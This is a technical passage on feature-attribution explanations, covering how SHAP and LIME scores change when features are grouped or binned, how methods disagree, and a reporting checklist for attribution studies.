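Ramaswamy and colleagues define levels for both properties. An explanation can match the scores of all the classes, or only the predicted class. It can describe a concept with any number, a probability, or a yes or no. They consider yes or no the easiest for people to use. Understandability also depends on the number of concepts and the complexity of the two functions. Ramaswamy and colleagues held both constant by using 16 concepts and linear functions.

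For example, suppose the output is 5 times the degree to which "striped" is present. For two photos with degrees of 0.6 and 1, the outputs are 3 and 5. A yes-or-no explanation treats both photos as striped, so it has to predict the same output for each. Its best prediction is 4, which is wrong by 1 for both photos.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this loss on 2-class, 16-class and 365-class versions of a ResNet-18 that recognises places. For the 365-class version, they explained only the 20 classes most common in the labelled images. The table shows the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the model's, for explanations fitted to match all the scores.

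| How the explanation describes a concept | 2 classes | 16 classes | 365 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 | 4.12 |
| Any number | 0.93 | 1.26 | 2.20 |

Describing concepts with unrestricted numbers instead of yes-or-no labels cut the error by between about a half and three quarters. Some of that difference may have another cause, because the yes-or-no version used the human labels themselves, while the numerical version used concepts predicted from the model's activations. If the model did not detect a bed that a person had labelled, the yes-or-no explanation would be wrong for that reason, not because "yes" is less precise than a number.

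The pattern also did not hold for explanations fitted to match only the predicted class. In the two-class model, the distance was 7.13 with yes or no and 15.08 with unrestricted numbers. The distance measures how well an explanation matches the full set of scores, which these explanations were not fitted to do. A user who only wants to know why the model chose "indoor" over "outdoor" may not need the exact scores, so a simple explanation could be faithful enough for that purpose.

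Faithfulness and readability don't always conflict. Leaving "film" out of the explanation of "not good film" makes it shorter but no less faithful, because the word has no effect. In Delaunay's tests, whole words were about as faithful as subwords and easier to read. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts per class, the errors of MCD and HU-MCD fell at first and then levelled off. For CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, extra concepts helped only slightly or made at least one of the errors worse. Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at the point where the error stops falling, since further concepts make the explanation harder to read without making it more faithful.

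## Checking whether scores survive a change of units, and reporting the choices

Each importance score is assigned to a unit, so changing the units can change the scores even if the model stays the same. A useful check is to explain the same prediction again with different units. Some changes in the scores follow from arithmetic alone, and it helps to identify these before interpreting the results.

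### Merging and splitting units

In the running example, the Shapley values for "not good film" are −3 for "not", 1 for "good" and 0 for "film". Treating "not good" as a single unit replaces the first two scores with −2, so the +1 for "good" disappears. Grouping the words as "not" and "good film" instead gives scores of −3 and 1, so the positive score reappears.

A merged unit's score isn't always the sum of the scores it replaces, as it is here. Suppose a model outputs 1 when b and at least one of two duplicates, a and a′, are present, and 0 otherwise. For example, b could be a steady job, and a and a′ two columns that both record a good credit history. If we add the three units in random order, b completes the requirement unless it comes first, so it scores 2/3 and each duplicate scores 1/6. If we merge the duplicates, whichever of the two remaining units comes second completes the requirement,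 so both score 1/2. The job's score falls by a quarter, although neither that unit nor the model has changed.

This happens because the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the units involved, so each unit's share depends on how many there are. If the model needed both columns instead of just one, merging them would have the opposite effect.

| Output is 1 when | Job, separate columns | Credit history in total, separate columns | Job, merged columns | Credit history, merged columns |
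|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and at least one of a and a′ are present | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b, a and a′ are all present | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Occlusion is even more sensitive to duplicates. In the first model, it scores each credit column 0 but the merged unit 1.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and features in different groups are independent. "Not good" and "film" meet the first condition because no term of the model's formula involves both. The second condition matters only for the conditional value function, which the paper uses. When the conditions fail, adding up the scores of several columns generally gives a different answer from scoring them as one unit. To get a score for "credit history", it is therefore better to make it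 a unit from the start than to add up its columns' scores. Grouping also reduces computation, since sorting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³.

The axioms don't help choose the groups. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) proves that the four axioms determine a unique set of scores for any given grouping, so 2/3 and 1/2 are both correct for their own units. Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping features, and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. The choice of grouping can also be abused. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), which is about valuing training data, describes a "shell company attack" in which splitting a group of data into smaller groups can raise its total score.

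### Binned ages and merged categories

Analysts working with tables often change the units before anyone thinks about an explanation, by binning a column or merging categories. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how this affects SHAP scores. They used two sets of US census records from Virginia. One has 46,144 people and 8 features, for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features, for predicting public health insurance. They built the models with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

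On the income data, the researchers binned age, retrained the model and checked how far age moved in the feature importance ranking for each person. It moved by as many as 20 places, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five. On average, age looked less important when there were fewer bins.

Age could move 20 places with only 8 features because each category of a feature, such as each occupation, had its own column and its own score. Many of the columns that age moved past may have had scores close to zero. The model was also retrained, and a model that sees only five age groups can learn less from age. The lower score may therefore correctly reflect that the retrained model relies on age less.

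Hwang and colleagues measured the importance of race by adding up the scores of all the race columns. On the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought that importance close to zero. The researchers suspect that being White is a strong signal by itself and that the merger dilutes it.

They then considered a lender that wants to hide its model's reliance on age from an auditor, who can query the model but receives only data the lender has prepared. For a 30-year-old applicant in a dataset where most people are between 30 and 50, SHAP treats age as absent by filling in other people's ages, which can change the output a lot. If the lender groups ages into bins such as "below 50", the replacement usually falls in the same bin, so age seems to have little effect. For one person in the income data, binning moved age from first to fifth place in importance, even though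 the model was the same.

The lender can also search for the bin edges that push age furthest down the ranking. In the experiments, this usually worked better than using bins of equal width. According to the paper's description of its set-up, the model stayed fixed during these attacks, but the mathematical description uses a model trained on the binned data.

An auditor with the original data could sometimes notice the trick, because SHAP scores have to add up to the model's output. With two age bins on the income data, the scores implied the model's original decision for only 88.6 per cent of people. But with merged race categories they did so for at least 98 per cent, so this check would catch very little. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover how the data was prepared. To check that, the auditor needs the original columns and the code that transforms them.

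### SHAP and LIME with a frozen model

A change in a score means little if running the same method again would have changed it just as much. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared SHAP with LIME and added a control for this by measuring how much scores changed when the same method was rerun. The model was a random forest, another combination of decision trees, trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 and then kept fixed. In the binned conditions, the model received the midpoint of each person's age bin instead of their age.

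The six conditions used 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people (*quantile* bins). Each condition used three runs of KernelSHAP and five of LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people. The *noise floor* is the typical change in the score for age between two runs on the unbinned data. The table shows the typical change in that score after binning, divided by each method's noise floor.

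| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, quantile | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's scores changed by more than the noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in only two. A ratio of change to noise below 1 means that someone who ran LIME once on each version of the data couldn't tell the effect of binning from chance. It doesn't rule out an effect, because the binned and unbinned runs shared their random draws, while the runs behind the noise floor did not.

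Binning barely changed the rankings. For both methods and in every condition, the median overlap between the top three features before and after binning was 100%, and the median correlation between the full rankings was at least 0.979, where 1 means identical rankings. Binning would usually not affect a report of the three most important features, but it would often change the reported score for age.

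Ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the change. At most 7 of the 120 people got a different predicted class. Depending on the condition, 45 to 94 per cent of people kept the same predicted class but had an unusually large change in their SHAP score for age. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545.

Patel also proves what the new KernelSHAP scores describe. Let q be the step that replaces an age with the midpoint of its bin, x the person whose prediction needs explaining, and B the background rows that supply values for absent features. Then

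KernelSHAP(f ∘ q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B)),

where f ∘ q means binning first and then running the model. The left side explains the model with a binning step in front of it. The right side explains the original model, but for a person and a background whose ages are already binned.

The proof follows from how KernelSHAP builds its test inputs, by copying some values from x and the rest from a background row. Suppose the person in x is 40, the person in the background row is 60, and age is split into three bins of equal width. The bins containing these ages have midpoints 29.2 and 53.5. The model receives 29.2 when age is present and 53.5 when it is absent, whether the binning happens before or after the copying. All the inputs are the same in both cases, so the scores are too. The same reasoning applies to exact Shapley values with the marginal value function.

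The binned explanation is therefore correct for somebody aged 29.2 whose other details match the applicant's. In the fixed-model attack, the lender has explained this different input and presented the result as the applicant's own explanation, so the attack doesn't show that one input has two equally valid sets of SHAP scores.

No such equivalence holds for LIME, which draws new ages on the original scale and fits a straight line to outputs that now change in steps. LIME's scores may look stable only because the line averages out those steps. They may also change less than SHAP's because LIME's intercept can absorb a change in the output, whereas SHAP has to divide any such change among the features. Patel could not separate these explanations, so the smaller response is not a reason to prefer LIME. The main experiment also ran with LIME's default binning off, but ordinary users may not know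 that it is on by default.

Patel's experiment supports the finding of Hwang and colleagues that binning changes SHAP scores, but it reports much smaller changes in the rankings. This is partly because Patel gave each categorical feature a single score, so the ranking had only 12 entries, and reported typical shifts where the earlier paper emphasised large ones. Retraining probably contributed too. When Patel trained a second forest on ages in quantile bins, the SHAP score for age changed about twice as much as it had with five quantile bins and the frozen model. The experiment covered one column, one dataset and one kind of model, which isn't enough to conclude that rankings generally survive binning.

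The noise floor for SHAP may also be too low, because the repeated runs drew new combinations of present and absent features but apparently reused the same 40 background rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew 100 new background rows for each of five runs. For a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, two runs on the same person disagreed about the most important feature 43 per cent of the time. A better way of choosing the rows reduced this to 32 per cent. On two smaller datasets, the top feature kept its place in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

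The scores changed little in those experiments, the reverse of what happened with binned ages. The gaps between scores may explain both results, because a tiny change can reorder features with nearly equal scores, while even a large change may leave the order intact when the gaps are wide. A stability study should therefore report both the scores and the ranking. Using cluster centres as the background made the runs much more consistent, but the top three features then often differed from those computed with the full training data. A fixed background gives repeatable scores, but they measure importance only relative to that background.

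### When two methods disagree

Two methods can also give different scores for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into such disagreement. The data scientists said two methods disagreed when they gave different top features, a different order of features or different signs. Nearly all of them thought the numbers from two methods were not comparable.

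The researchers then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a collection of news articles, and a set of photographs. For the news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the word in fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 positions in their rankings. For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP both scored superpixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

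Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the units divide the image. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the methods along with the units. Integrated Gradients scores a value's total contribution, while SmoothGrad scores a slope, as in the earlier sugar example. The same split appeared in the tables, where all the methods scored the same few columns. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient-times-input, but the two pairs disagreed. So the methods would probably disagree somewhat about photographs whatever the units.

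*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, compares how SHAP and LIME rank features for a whole model rather than for single predictions. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features. They put 20 of the 28 pairs of those eight in the same order, which could easily happen by chance. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The system passes only the top four features to a language model that writes the explanation, so the choice of method could determine whether the explanation mentions home ownership.

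Practitioners have no settled way to deal with this. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 per cent of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do. Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and use the same units.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
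3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a larger budget.
4. Treat the disagreement as real only if these checks don't account for it.

In the running example, "good" has an occlusion score of −1 and a Shapley value of 1. Both methods explain the same output with the same words, remove words by deleting them, and compute their scores exactly, so none of these choices accounts for the disagreement. The disagreement shows that "good" interacts with another word, because otherwise the two scores would be equal.

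### What to report

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five choices.

| Choice | Question it settles | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a unit to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the prediction compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | How do the inputs move from the reference to their actual values? | Integrated Gradients |
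| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as close to the original? | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
| Conservation rule | Which total must stay the same as a method passes scores backwards through a network? | DeepLIFT |

This list omits the choice of units, which can matter just as much. In the loan example, the job scored 2/3 with separate columns and 1/2 with merged ones, though all five choices on the list could be the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey do include units in the ten-item reporting checklist they propose for authors and reviewers. Its second item covers what counts as a feature, how features are grouped, and any processing of the scores before display.

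That item records the units but doesn't include a test with different ones. The record below, which describes the Shapley values for "not good film", therefore adds an eleventh row to the checklist.

| Item | What to report | Record for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, output and input | The formula −n + 3g − 4ng; a sentiment rating of −2 for "not good film"; one prediction |
| 2 | Units and display | Three words; signed scores without rescaling |
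| 3 | Baseline | The phrase with every word deleted, which has an output of 0 |
| 4 | Meaning of absence | Deleting the word |
| 5 | Path or sampling | None; all eight combinations of words |
| 6 | Axioms | Completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity all hold |
| 7 | Approximation and randomness | None; every run gives −3, 1 and 0 |
| 8 | Sanity check | Swapping the weights of "not" and "good" (−1 and 3) changes their scores to 1 and −3 |
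| 9 | Faithfulness and stability | Used as weights, the scores have a mean squared error of 2 over the eight phrases; deleting "film" leaves the other two scores unchanged |
| 10 | Known problems | "Not film" is an unnatural phrase; the interaction of −4 is split equally; deleting "good" raises the rating, despite its positive score |
| Added | Scores with other units | "Not good" and "film": −2 and 0. "Not" and "good film": −3 and 1 |

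A real record needs more care, especially about randomness. Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for a credit model explained with TreeSHAP, and enter "no sampling error" because the calculation is exact. But their baseline is a sample of 1,000 rows, and a different sample would give somewhat different scores. The entry is correct only for those rows, so the record should either identify them or show how much the scores vary across samples.

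For a binned column, the second item on the checklist should include the bin edges, the value that stands for each bin, and whether the model was trained on the bins. The checklist covers only methods that score parts of the input, so concept explanations need one more item giving the gap between the model's output and the output rebuilt from the concepts.
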